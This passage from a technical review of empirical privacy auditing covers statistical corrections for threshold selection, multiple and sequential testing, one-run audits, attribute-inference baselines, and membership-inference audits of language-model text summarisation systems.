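The valid methods lowered the five uncorrected bounds by 5% to 93%, with the largest relative drops at small epsilons. For proven epsilons of 4 or more, the corrected bounds are 46% to 75% of the proven value. The uncorrected method of Nasr and colleagues gave 78% to 88%, which looks almost tight. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's bound of 7.21 on MNIST comes from the same paper as the second row. Dorseuil and colleagues didn't recompute it, but it is probably also too high for a 95% bound.

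Jagielski and colleagues chose their threshold on separate runs, so their bounds were valid. A more efficient method later raised these bounds by up to 40%, partly through a better criterion for choosing the threshold. At a proven epsilon of 2, choosing the threshold with the highest bound instead of the highest ratio of true to false positives raised the bound from 0.37 to 0.46, still with separate runs. Using the runs more efficiently raised it to 0.52.

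Dorseuil and colleagues point out that part of each drop in the table comes from the valid methods being conservative, not from selection bias. In the simulations, these methods failed in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. The researchers also write in the abstract that the published audits exceed the proven limits up to four times as often as they should. That figure comes from the simulations, since they didn't measure how often the bounds on real models fail. They still consider the uncorrected bounds informative as estimates of leakage, but not as certified lower bounds.

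### Five ways to choose a threshold

The permitted probability of a false alarm is γ, so γ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. In this example, the auditor has trained an attacker for the faulty counting service and has 1,000 further runs on each file.

The auditor can **fix the threshold in advance** and compute a Clopper-Pearson limit for each error rate with error probability γ/2. This doesn't weaken the bound if the threshold is good, but a poor choice such as 104 usually gives a bound of zero. An auditor who doesn't know the scale of the scores can fix a proportion instead, for example by setting the threshold so that 7% of the "value 0" test outputs exceed it. Dorseuil and colleagues note that the same formula remains valid.

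The auditor can hold out some runs, choose the threshold on the others, and compute the bound on the held-out runs, again with γ/2 for each rate. The bound then depends on fewer runs, and an unlucky threshold can make it much lower.

The auditor fixes a grid of m thresholds in advance and computes two confidence limits at each threshold, each with error probability γ/(2m). By the union bound, the probability that any of the 2m limits is wrong is at most γ, so the auditor can report the best of the m results. This is called the Bonferroni correction. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) takes the grid from separate calibration runs, spacing the thresholds so that equal shares of the calibration scores fall between them.

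**Use a band for all thresholds.** The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a measured distribution can stray from the true one at any point. With probability at least 1 − γ, the following holds for both error rates and all thresholds at once:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(2/γ) / (2n))

With 1,000 runs, the margin is 0.043, compared with 0.075 for Shi and Ma's method. The auditor doesn't need a grid, but the margin is the same for rare and common outputs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, for example, the upper limit is 5.3%, so thresholds far in the tail are useless.

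In K-fold selection, the auditor divides the runs into K parts, chooses a threshold on one part and computes a bound on the others. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the highest of the K bounds. Each bound has an error probability of γ/K, or γ/(2K) per rate.

| Method | Runs per file behind each bound | Typical bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 101 | 1,000 | 1.70 |
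| Half of the runs held out | 500 | 1.58 |
| Grid of 10 thresholds | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| Grid of 100 thresholds | 1,000 | 1.49 |
| Band for all thresholds | 1,000 | 1.47 |
| K-fold selection, K = 5 | 800 | 1.57 |

These figures assume every method selects a threshold of 101, except the band, which does best near 100.85. All of them refute the claim of epsilon = 1, so a violation this large is still detectable after the corrections.

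None of the methods is always best. K-fold selection came first or second in every audit that Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed, and they suggest it as a default. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is selection too. (The "best valid" figures in their own table have this flaw, so an auditor who commits to one method may see a larger drop.)

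### Several attackers and several pairs

If an auditor tests 20 independent pairs of datasets, each at 95% confidence, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The actual probability is lower because the Clopper-Pearson method is conservative. For the correct version of the counting service, with 1,000 runs per file and a threshold of 101, a single test raises a false alarm in about 0.5% of audits, and at least one of 20 tests does so in about 9%, which is still above the permitted 5%.

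The union bound also works here. For M combinations of pair, attacker and threshold, each limit gets an error probability of γ/(2M), whether or not the combinations are independent. M must count every combination tried, including those that showed no evidence of leakage. This correction lowers the typical bound for the faulty service from 1.70 to 1.55 with 20 pairs, and to about 1.43 with 20 pairs, three attackers and ten thresholds (600 combinations).

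The alternative is to explore on validation runs, select one pair and one attacker, and test only those on fresh runs, which needs no correction for multiple tests. This is usually the better plan when runs take little compute, because the auditor can use a few hundred runs on each pair and save the large test for the most promising one.

*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* shows how easily a false alarm could arise. It audits a generator that independently flips each possible connection in a network, with a probability that gives exactly the claimed epsilon. The auditors tested 30 connections in a small social network and computed a separate 95% bound for each, using 2,000 test runs per dataset. The highest of the 30 bounds was 1.014 at a claimed epsilon of 1, and 5.024 at a claimed epsilon of 5. The paper describes the maximum as a summary and doesn't report a violation.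 At a claimed epsilon of 1, roughly a quarter of such audits would produce at least one bound above 1 even if the generator were correct. Dividing the error probability among the 30 connections would lower the 1.014 to about 0.95.

Choosing the better of the two epsilon formulas or reporting bounds for several values of delta needs no correction, because all the bounds follow from the same two limits.

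### Runs that are not independent

The binomial formula also requires the runs on a dataset to be independent. If a service caches its answers and returns each one ten times, 1,000 runs contain only 100 independent results, and the auditor's margins are about three times too narrow. About a fifth of audits of the correct counting service would then produce a bound above 1.

Shared random seeds are most harmful when they connect training runs to test runs. Suppose the auditor's script restarts the random number generator from the same seed before each batch, so the first test run has the same noise as the first training run. An attacker that has stored the training noise can subtract each possible true count, 100 and 101, from the published count and check which result matches the stored noise. It will make almost no mistakes, even against a sound mechanism. Within the test set, a run on one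 dataset can safely share a seed with a run on the other, because the union bound allows the two error rates to depend on each other.

If the vendor's software reuses its seed in normal operation, the fault is real. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) lists fixed seeds among the bugs that audits should catch. The auditor therefore has to find out who set the seed.

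Some auditors accept dependent scores so that they can train fewer models. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* draws 10, 100 or 1,000 scores from each trained model instead of one, which reduces the number of models needed by a factor of up to 100. It reports that the estimates stayed faithful for training procedures that satisfy differential privacy. An auditor who is testing whether a procedure satisfies differential privacy can't assume that condition, so the method is better suited to exploratory work than to a final judgement.

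### Stopping early

Checking the bound after every few runs and stopping as soon as it exceeds the claim makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* illustrates this with a standard 5% test, repeated after each new observation of pure noise. Within 200 observations, the test had wrongly detected an effect in about 24% of 1,000 simulations, and if it continued indefinitely it would do so every time. Adding a few more runs after a near miss also raises the false-alarm rate.

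An auditor who wants to check the results three times, say after 100, 300 and 1,000 runs, can plan these checks in advance and use an error probability of γ/3 for each. Sequential tests permit a check after every run.

González and colleagues base their audit on betting. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets against the vendor's claim in each round. The bets must be fair or unfavourable to the auditor if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, however long the auditor plays. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore reject the claim at 95% confidence.

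A simple version for the counting service uses the frozen attacker. In round t, the auditor runs the service once on each file and updates the money K:

K_t = K_(t−1) · (1 + λ · (x_t − e^ε · y_t − δ))

Here x_t is 1 if the attacker answers "value 1" for the file with value 1, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, y_t is 1 if the attacker answers "value 1" for the file with value 0, and 0 otherwise. The stake λ must be between 0 and 1/(e^ε + δ) so that K never becomes negative. If the claim is true, the average of x_t is at most e^ε times the average of y_t, plus δ, so K can't grow on average.

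With ε = 1, δ = 0 and λ = 0.25, the money rises by 25% after a true positive alone, falls by 68% after a false positive alone, falls by 43% after both, and stays the same after neither. Against the faulty service with a threshold of 101, the money reaches 20 after fewer than 70 rounds on average. A fixed audit with 100 runs per file would miss this fault four times in ten.

González and colleagues' program learns from past outputs which function best separates the two datasets, and adjusts the stake as it goes, so it doesn't need a trained attacker. They tested it on four faulty programs that compute an average and use the exact number of records where they shouldn't. At a claimed epsilon of 0.01, it detected three of them in all 20 repetitions, after an average of 192 to 331 pairs of outputs. It detected the fourth in 85% of repetitions, after about 1,140 pairs. An earlier test with a fixed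 sample of 500,000 outputs had missed two of the four. The method never rejected the correct programs. However, it becomes weak above an epsilon of about 0.6, because its statistic is then close to its maximum whether or not the claim is true.

The test in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* compares a classifier's error rates with the claimed trade-off curve and works at larger epsilons. At epsilon = 0.01, it needed an average of 61 and 81 pairs of outputs on two of the same faulty programs, instead of 264 and 331. At epsilon = 0.1, it needed 72 and 115 instead of 562 and 920. Its guarantee is approximate but becomes exact as the initial sample grows, and it requires further assumptions if the classifier keeps learning during the test. A betting test is easier to defend if the vendor disputes the result, because Ville's inequality holds for any number of runs.

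Betting also lets auditors combine their work. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) explains that, for tests of this type, a second scientist can follow up an inconclusive experiment and multiply the two results. If one auditor ends with 8 units and another reaches 3 on fresh runs, the product is 24, which refutes the claim.

### Bayesian bounds

Unlike a confidence bound, a Bayesian bound depends on a *prior*, a distribution that describes which error rates are plausible before the test. The auditor updates the prior with the error counts from the test. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* uses a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for each rate, so k errors in n runs give a Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2) distribution. The auditor can then calculate, for any epsilon, the probability that the guarantee allows the two true error rates together. The 95% lower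 bound is the epsilon at which this probability is 5%.

The Bayesian method uses the data more efficiently than separate limits on the two rates. In the paper's example, with 100 runs per dataset, 65 true positives and 25 false positives, its 90% interval for epsilon is 0.52 to 1.27, while separate intervals give 0.30 to 1.49. To estimate epsilon to within 0.15 for an attacker with 60% accuracy, it needed just over 500 samples instead of about 1,500. In the running example with 1,000 runs per file, it would raise the bound from 1.70 to about 1.80.

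The 95% level doesn't limit how often repeated audits raise false alarms, and the same is true of the bound that Ganev and colleagues computed for MST and AIM. For example, a mechanism that ignores its input has a true epsilon of 0, but the two estimated rates are never certain to be equal, so for delta = 0 the Bayesian lower bound is above 0 in every audit.

The excess is tiny and wouldn't matter for a claim of epsilon = 1, but it can matter for very strong claims. For example, suppose a mechanism reports one private bit and flips it just often enough to have an epsilon of exactly 0.01. With 1,000 runs per dataset, a 95% Bayesian bound would exceed 0.01 in about 12% of audits. The Clopper-Pearson bound is safer for a public accusation against a vendor. Bayesian bounds suit developers who want a good estimate from few runs.

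They don't remove selection bias either. Dorseuil and colleagues list *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* among the papers that appear to report the best threshold without a correction.

### What to disclose

The bound alone doesn't tell a reader how many others the auditor discarded. A report should therefore include:

- the exact claim, the software version and the dates of the runs
- every pair of datasets, attacker and threshold the auditor tried, and which runs the auditor used to choose among them
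- the number of training, validation and test runs per dataset, including failed runs, and how the auditor or the service set the random seeds
- the stopping rule and every occasion on which the auditor looked at the test results
- the four counts of right and wrong answers for each test, the confidence level and the formula for the bound
- any assumption behind the bound, such as a Gaussian trade-off curve or a Bayesian prior
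- the code and, where the vendor permits it, the stored outputs

*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proposes stricter rules for audits that check whether synthetic data is useful enough for a stated purpose. The auditor writes down the candidates, analyses, tolerances and planned checks, then locks the plan with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. The audit must also include a negative control, a candidate bad enough that it has to fail. In a privacy audit, the low-noise version that the auditor builds to check the attacker can also serve as this control.

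An earlier release of their software dropped a factor of four from a variance term, which made its bounds too narrow. They could correct the published figures because the code and results were available. They also locked the plans for their two main rounds only in a local file and gave them a public timestamp after the audits, so outsiders have to trust them about the order of events. A privacy auditor can avoid this problem by sending the fingerprint to the vendor before the first test run.

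## Auditing from one run, or with attributes that can be guessed anyway

The audits described so far need hundreds or thousands of runs and an auditor who can choose the target's private value. But training a large model even once may use up the auditor's budget. An auditor may also have to work with a release based on real patients, whose diagnoses can often be guessed from their age or medication. Tests exist for both situations, but they miss violations that the standard procedure would find, and some rest on assumptions that an outsider can't check.

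### Many targets in one run

With one target, a single run gives the attacker only one guess, which proves nothing. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, therefore use many targets in the same run. They toss a separate fair coin for each target record to decide whether it goes into the training data, then train the model once. The attacker scores each target, for example by how much training reduced the model's loss on it. The attacker then guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.

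To test attribute swaps, the auditor flips a coin for each target record to choose between two versions of it. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) analyse this form of the game in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* The only requirement is that changing any one coin flip produces a neighbouring dataset.

The limit on correct guesses follows from the odds. Fix the output, and suppose that the attacker even knows the results of all the other coins. The odds on the remaining coin were even before the run, and the output can change them by a factor of at most e^ε. A guess is therefore right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 73.1% for epsilon = 1. For v correct answers out of r guesses and delta = 0, this gives

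Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[Bin(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v]

The 95% lower bound is the largest epsilon for which the right-hand side is at most 5%. Ten correct guesses out of ten are enough to refute a claim of epsilon = 1, and 1,000 out of 1,000 give a bound of 5.8. If the claim uses the add/remove relation, a swap may leak twice as much, so the auditor halves the bound.

Auditors had attacked many records in one run before, but had to assume that the resulting guesses were independent. The proof by Steinke and colleagues requires only the coin flips to be independent.

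Suppose the faulty counting service now publishes a table of how many patients have the condition in each of 1,000 districts. It claims epsilon = 1 for a change of one patient's diagnosis, but again adds noise of scale 0.5 instead of 1. The auditor places one target in each district, tosses a coin for each, and runs the service once. After subtracting the known background counts, the attacker has a noisy 0 or 1 for each target.

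An attacker that guesses for every target, with a threshold of 0.5, typically gets 816 of 1,000 right, for a bound of about 1.35. It does better by answering "has the condition" only from 1 upwards and "does not" only from 0 downwards. It then makes about 568 guesses, of which 500 are right, and the bound rises to about 1.78. That is slightly more than the 1.70 from 2,000 runs of the original service, because the formula tests one rate with an error probability of 5% instead of two with 2.5% each. (The auditor has to fix the rule for abstaining in advance, for the reasons given in the previous section.)

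### The price of a positive delta

If the claim includes a positive δ, the probability of a false alarm can increase by up to 2mδ, where m is the number of targets. The increase is often much smaller, but the formula has to allow for a mechanism that exposes many targets at once on the rare occasions when it fails.

Steinke and colleagues show how far a one-run bound can fall below the true epsilon, using a simulated mechanism that adds Gaussian noise to each of 100,000 coins separately. Its true epsilon is 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001. The best one-run lower bound is 2.68, from 1,439 correct answers in 1,510 guesses. At an epsilon of 2.68, the same noise would give a delta about 390 times as large. They see no obvious general way to rule out mechanisms that fail for many people at once, so a black-box auditor has to accept the weaker bound.

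They also audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 targets and white-box access. For proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, before any correction for choosing the best number of guesses. Adding the targets reduced the model's accuracy at epsilon = 8 from 78% to 76%.

With black-box access and ordinary images as targets, the number of targets mattered more. The attacker had too few guesses when there were few targets, and the model could no longer memorise them all when there were many. Adding training images that weren't targets weakened the audit considerably. An outsider who controls the whole input should therefore try several numbers of targets on their own copy of the mechanism, and leave out non-target records unless the mechanism needs them.

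### Where one run cannot reach the true epsilon

With enough runs and a good pair of datasets, the standard audit approaches the true epsilon of any mechanism. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit often doesn't, even with the best possible attacker and delta = 0. They give three examples of mechanisms that have no finite epsilon but look almost private to a one-run audit.

One of these algorithms publishes a randomly chosen record in full. This completely exposes one person, but the attacker learns nothing about the other targets. Another publishes its whole input with a small probability and nothing otherwise, so a single run will probably miss the leak. The last one publishes only whether the number of "yes" values is odd or even. Someone who knows every value but one can work out the missing one, but the attacker in a one-run audit doesn't know any of the other values, so the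 output is useless to them.

They call this last problem *interference*, and it affects ordinary statistics too. Suppose a service publishes the exact number of people with a condition, and the auditor has randomised the diagnoses of all 1,000 people in the file. The attacker's best strategy is to answer "yes" for everyone if the count is above 500 and "no" if it is below. On average, only 51.3% of these answers are right. Abstaining doesn't help, because the attacker learns equally little about each person from the count. In the standard audit of the same service, with 1,000 known records and one coin, the attacker would be right every time.

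In general, a one-run audit approaches the true epsilon exactly when, for every value below the true epsilon, the number of targets whose odds shift by at least that much grows without limit as the auditor adds targets. These are the odds for an observer who sees the output but doesn't know the other coins. Mechanisms that process each record separately meet this condition, and so does the table of districts with one target in each.

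An audit can still work when a few people share each published count. If a service publishes exact counts for groups of five people, about one group in 16 will be all "yes" or all "no". Among 1,000 people, this reveals about 60 values with certainty, and the attacker can abstain on the rest. Keinan and colleagues prove that the audit stays tight as long as the group size grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of targets.

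Audits of DP-SGD reduce interference by giving each target a gradient that is nonzero in only one coordinate. In a simulation with 1,000 coordinates, a proven epsilon of 2 and 100 guesses, the average bound was 0.49 with one target per coordinate. Using eight targets per coordinate raised it to 0.62, because the attacker could pick its guesses from a larger pool, but this was still less than a third of the proven epsilon.

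They also propose an adaptive audit, in which the attacker learns the correct answer after each guess and can use it for the next. The bound stays valid because the limit on each guess already allows for an attacker who knows the other coins. In a simplified version of DP-SGD, the ordinary bound fell once there were more than five targets per coordinate, while the adaptive bound kept rising.

An auditor who can do ten runs can combine the two designs by tossing new coins before each run and adding up all the guesses. The same inequality applies to the total, and the auditor has ten chances to see a revealing output instead of one.

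### When the best guess needs no output

If the auditor can't set the private values, a successful attack may be mere imputation, where the attacker fills in a missing value from general knowledge. Suppose 90% of the patients in a file lack a condition, no public column indicates who has it, and the mechanism satisfies epsilon = 1 with delta = 0 for a swap of the diagnosis.

Before the release, the odds that a given patient lacks the condition are 9 to 1. The output can multiply or divide these odds by at most 2.72, so they end up between 3.3 to 1 and 24.5 to 1. "Lacks the condition" is therefore always the better guess, and no attacker can be right more than 90% of the time. An attacker who always gives this answer reaches 90% without looking at the output, so an auditor can't learn anything about the mechanism from an attack with 90% accuracy.

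If an attacker can already guess an attribute with 90% accuracy, an attack accuracy of 90% doesn't show that the mechanism is private. The output can change the attacker's best guess only if epsilon is above ln 9, or about 2.2. A service that claims an epsilon of 1 but has a true epsilon of 2 would leave the attacker at exactly 90%, so an auditor who measured only accuracy couldn't detect the fault with any amount of data.

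Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derive a limit for attributes with two values that are not equally likely. If q is the share of people with the more common value and f is the claimed trade-off curve, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − min over α of [q · α + (1 − q) · f(α)]

For delta = 0, this simplifies to the larger of q and e^ε / (1 + e^ε). They also prove a more general bound, which covers attributes with any number of values and the reconstruction of whole records:

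success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the success rate of the best attacker who doesn't see the output. For epsilon = 1, the two limits compare as follows.

| Share with the more common value | Limit for two-valued attributes | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 85.3% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The general bound is looser because it uses only the average baseline. The attacker who always answers "lacks the condition" is right about 100% of patients without it and 0% of patients with it. With delta = 0, the guarantee fixes both rates, so the average stays at 90%. The general bound treats the 90% as if it were the chance of a correct guess for each patient, and a 90% chance could rise to 96.3%.

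The general bound is looser, but it has the advantage of being valid even when the auditor knows only the average baseline. Suppose the public columns make the diagnosis 99% predictable for half of the patients and 60% predictable for the other half, so the average baseline is 79.5%. A mechanism that satisfies epsilon = 1 can raise accuracy in the second group to 73.1%, and overall accuracy to 86%. An auditor who enters 79.5% as q in the formula for two-valued attributes gets a limit of 79.5% and wrongly reports a violation. The general bound gives a limit of 92.5%, which avoids this error.

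It is also nearly exact for attributes with many equally likely values. With 100 values and epsilon = 1, it allows a success rate of up to 2.72%, while the true limit is 2.67%.

Its main use is to explain a claim to people who have to decide whether to accept it. The state-level data of the 2020 US Census have an epsilon of 10.6 at a tiny delta. Kulynych and colleagues report that a standard calculation from these two numbers gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on an attacker's gain over the baseline. Their own bound, computed from the mechanism's full trade-off curve, is 52 points.

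The accuracy of an attacker that abstains must be compared with a different limit. If the guessed value has a prior probability of p, the guess is right with a probability of at most p · e^ε / (p · e^ε + 1 − p). When 90% of people lack the condition and ε = 1, an attacker that answers "lacks the condition" only when the output supports it can be right in up to 96.1% of its answers, even against a mechanism that satisfies its privacy claim. Steinke and colleagues cover this case by extending their theorem to coins with unequal probabilities.

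Measuring the true-positive and false-positive rates separately doesn't solve the problem here, although it did when a coin set the diagnosis. Suppose 80% of people with diabetes take a certain drug, and 2% of other people do. An attacker who guesses diabetes from the drug alone has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The usual formula then gives an epsilon of 3.7, even though the attacker has seen no output from the mechanism.

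The baseline therefore has to come from the best available model for predicting the private attribute from the public columns. That model should be trained on other people from the same population. If it is weak, the auditor will mistake imputation for leakage. An attacker may learn from a synthetic dataset that a certain drug indicates diabetes. Differential privacy permits a release to reveal general medical knowledge like this, and the baseline should already include it. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a data owner has the opposite incentive and can make a release look safer by choosing an unrealistically low baseline.

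### Audits that randomise the labels

In machine learning, the private attribute is often the label that the model learns to predict. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) removes the imputation problem by giving some training images a random wrong label. The attacker must then decide which of two wrong labels an image received. Neither label fits the image, so general knowledge about images doesn't help, and the baseline accuracy is 50%.

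They tested two training methods on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. PATE-FM trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the labelled data and combines their votes with added noise. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones. For PATE-FM, the epsilon estimated from the attack was up to three orders of magnitude below the proven limit. By this measure PATE-FM protected labels much better than ALIBI, although ALIBI had the stronger proven guarantee.

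Malek and colleagues urge readers to interpret such estimates critically. That caution matters here because a wrong label reaches only one teacher, whose vote matters only when the others are almost tied. Randomly chosen images may rarely produce a near-tie, so an attacker who deliberately creates one might learn much more.

The method also puts wrong labels in the training data, and too many of them make the model worse. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original labels and measures what the attacker gains from the output. Its *additive advantage* is the accuracy of the best attacker who sees the output minus the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the public columns.

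One mechanism they study is randomised response, which flips each label with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the additive advantage is 23 percentage points if both labels are equally likely, and smaller otherwise. On one of their datasets it was 0.095 points. If one label had a 90% probability, it would be exactly zero.

The advantage can be zero even when an observer learns something. If randomised response reports that a patient has the condition, the probability that this is true rises from 10% to 23%. The better guess is still that the patient lacks the condition, but an insurer might care about the increase. The *multiplicative advantage* measures it as the change in the logarithm of the odds, which here is 1, the most that epsilon = 1 allows.

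The two measures differ most for mechanisms without added noise. Some advertising systems divide people into random groups and publish only the share of positive labels in each group. With groups of eight people and 10% positive labels on average, the additive advantage is about 0.01 percentage points. But 43% of the groups have no positive labels, and for those groups the published share reveals every label with certainty. In experiments by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, differentially private methods matched or beat plain grouping at all or most privacy levels.

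An auditor can't use either average to refute a claimed epsilon directly. The baseline varies by person, and the calculation requires the probability of each output for each label, which is known only for simple mechanisms. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no side information about individuals and that nobody has used the same data in another release.

### Observational auditing

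Kalemaj and colleagues obtain a bound on epsilon without changing any training data. They replace the coin that sets the label with a coin that decides which label the attacker sees. The game has five steps:

1. Train the model under test on the real records with their real labels.
2. For each record, draw an alternative label from the predictions of a second model, the *proxy*.
3. Toss a fair coin for each record to choose between the real and the alternative label.
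4. Show the attacker the record with the chosen label and let it guess where the label came from, or abstain.
5. Count the guesses and the correct guesses, as in a one-run audit.

If the proxy assigns a 3% probability to a user clicking on an advertisement, the alternative label is "click" in 3% of draws. Knowing this probability doesn't help an attacker tell the real label from the alternative, because both follow the same distribution. The attacker's baseline is 50% for every record, however unbalanced the labels are, and it can do better only if the model under test has memorised the real label.

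In the experiments, the attacker subtracts the proxy's predicted probability for the label from the model's. A large positive difference suggests a real label. The attacker gives more weight to labels to which the proxy assigns low probability, because the real and alternative labels are often identical, and then the attacker can only guess.

The key assumption is that nobody can tell the real labels from the alternative ones without the model under test. This assumption fails if the proxy is out of date. Suppose a new advertising campaign starts after the proxy is trained, and only the model under test has learned that people click on the new advertisements. The attacker can then recognise real labels even if that model has memorised nothing about individuals.

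To correct for this, the auditor needs an upper limit τ on the distance between the real and the proxy label distributions for each record. If there are only two labels, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities of a click. Each guess is then right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + (1 − τ) / (1 + τ))

Solving for epsilon gives a bound that is lower by ln((1 + τ) / (1 − τ)), which is 0.20 for τ = 0.1 and 0.62 for τ = 0.3. An outsider can't measure τ directly, because the data contain only one real label per record, not the probability of that label.

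Kalemaj and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For Criteo, a dataset of advertising records in which 3% of users clicked, they trained the proxy on one day's data and the model under test on the next day's, and attacked 200,000 records. They assumed the shift between the two days was small. For CIFAR-10, they trained the proxy and the model on separate halves of the data and attacked 10,000 images. The table gives the range of average bounds across several private training methods, with delta = 0.00001.

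| Claimed epsilon | CIFAR-10 | Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 2.13–2.53 | 1.31–1.60 |
| 10 | 1.86–2.22 | not tested |
| 8 | not tested | 1.26–1.48 |
| 4 | not tested | 1.04–1.28 |
| 2 | not tested | 0.52–0.71 |
| 1 | 0.43–0.90 | 0.40–0.61 |
| 0.1 | not tested | 0.06 |

The bounds were similar to those from a membership-inference attack on the same models. At a claimed epsilon of 1, the highest CIFAR-10 bound comes fairly close to the claim. The first row matters more for finding faults, because models trained on Criteo without any protection gave a bound of at most 1.60. This audit therefore couldn't have refuted a claim of epsilon = 2 even if the software had added no noise.

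The figures also depend on how the auditor calculates them. Each is the highest of 100 bounds, one for each number of guesses tried, with no correction for picking the highest. The formula with τ adds the number of records times delta to the probability of a false alarm. For Criteo, this added term is at least 2, so the formula can't refute anything. The experiments instead used a version based on trade-off curves and assumed the curves were Gaussian, which an outsider can't verify.

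A further test used artificial data and randomised response, whose true epsilon was known. The bounds were tight for epsilon between 1 and 4. For smaller epsilon, they were too high when the attacker guessed on only 0.1% of the records, and making more guesses fixed this.

Observational auditing is most practical for a company that monitors its own models. If a model trains continuously on new data, an earlier version can serve as the proxy, so the audit requires no extra training. An outsider who can submit invented records doesn't need the proxy or the assumption behind it, because they can randomise the labels before training.

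## Auditing systems that summarise or generate text with language models

A chatbot provider may want to use a language model to write public summaries of what people ask its assistant, and a hospital may want to use one to write artificial clinical notes that it can share in place of real ones. The auditor still compares runs on two inputs that differ in one person's data, but almost every step is harder.

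To audit text, the auditor must first devise a score that an attacker can compare with a threshold, whereas a published count is already a number. Private facts can also reappear in other words, as when a user writes "pyelonephritis" and the summary mentions a kidney infection. The guarantee may cover only one conversation, although the person to protect may have sent hundreds of messages. Runs also take a long time. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, needed 27 to 30 hours on one graphics processor to produce 100 releases with a small language model. At that rate, 1,000 runs on each of two datasets would take more than three weeks.

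### Scores for text

The simplest score checks whether a planted string appears in the output. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 invented conversations, then grouped the conversations by topic. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Dropping groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleting text that matched certain patterns reduced the number of affected groups to zero. However, the patterns included the format of the planted strings, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an identifier in an unexpected format. A search for exact strings also can't detect a paraphrased diagnosis.

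Other scores measure how well the target's text fits the release as a whole. One is the average similarity between the target's text and the most similar released texts. Another is the probability of the target's text under a bigram model, which learns from the release how often each word follows another.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replace the bigram model with a language model that they fine-tune on the released text. The score is

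log P_after(target text) − log P_before(target text)

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before fine-tuning. This can pick up faint traces of the target spread over thousands of released texts. They found it considerably more sensitive than earlier attacks on synthetic text. For an attribute swap, an auditor could fine-tune the model in the same way and compare the probabilities of the two versions of the target's text, which differ only in the private fact.

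The choice of target text matters as much as the choice of score. A string of random characters is easy to recognise if it reappears, but a language model is unlikely to generate anything like it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a compromise in which the target text begins like ordinary data and ends improbably. Mitchell and colleagues have a language model write the targets at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. The resulting text is unusual but mostly coherent.

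Sun and colleagues compared 32 scores, some based on shared wording and others on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The best score depended on the dataset, the generator and the privacy budget, so it makes sense to compute many scores and choose among them using validation runs.

### Urania's leakage test

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises chatbot conversations under a differential privacy guarantee. Urania converts each conversation into an embedding and groups similar conversations with a differentially private clustering algorithm. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups below a threshold. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model writes a summary of each group from its top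 keywords, without seeing the conversations.

The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons of the private steps. The claim covers one conversation under the add/remove relation. Liu and colleagues leave protection for users with several conversations to future work.

To measure leakage, they invented 100 conversations, 99 on everyday topics and one on a sensitive medical topic. They ran Urania 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. The attacker's score was the similarity between the sensitive conversation and the summary closest to it. They repeated the test on a similar pipeline without differential privacy.

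The attack's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.53 against Urania at epsilon = 21 and 0.58 against the unprotected pipeline. The ROC curve plots the attacker's true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect attacker.

Liu and colleagues interpret the AUC of 0.53 against Urania as strong privacy protection. The comparison with 0.58 doesn't support this, because the attack barely succeeded even against the pipeline with no privacy guarantee. With delta = 0, AUC has the same upper limit as accuracy, e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so an AUC of 0.58 implies an epsilon of only 0.32 for that pipeline. An attack this weak would probably also fail to detect that Urania had lost all its noise.

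The difference of 0.05 in AUC between the two pipelines could also be due to chance. With 100 runs of each kind, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the standard error of the difference is almost 0.06, which is larger than the difference.

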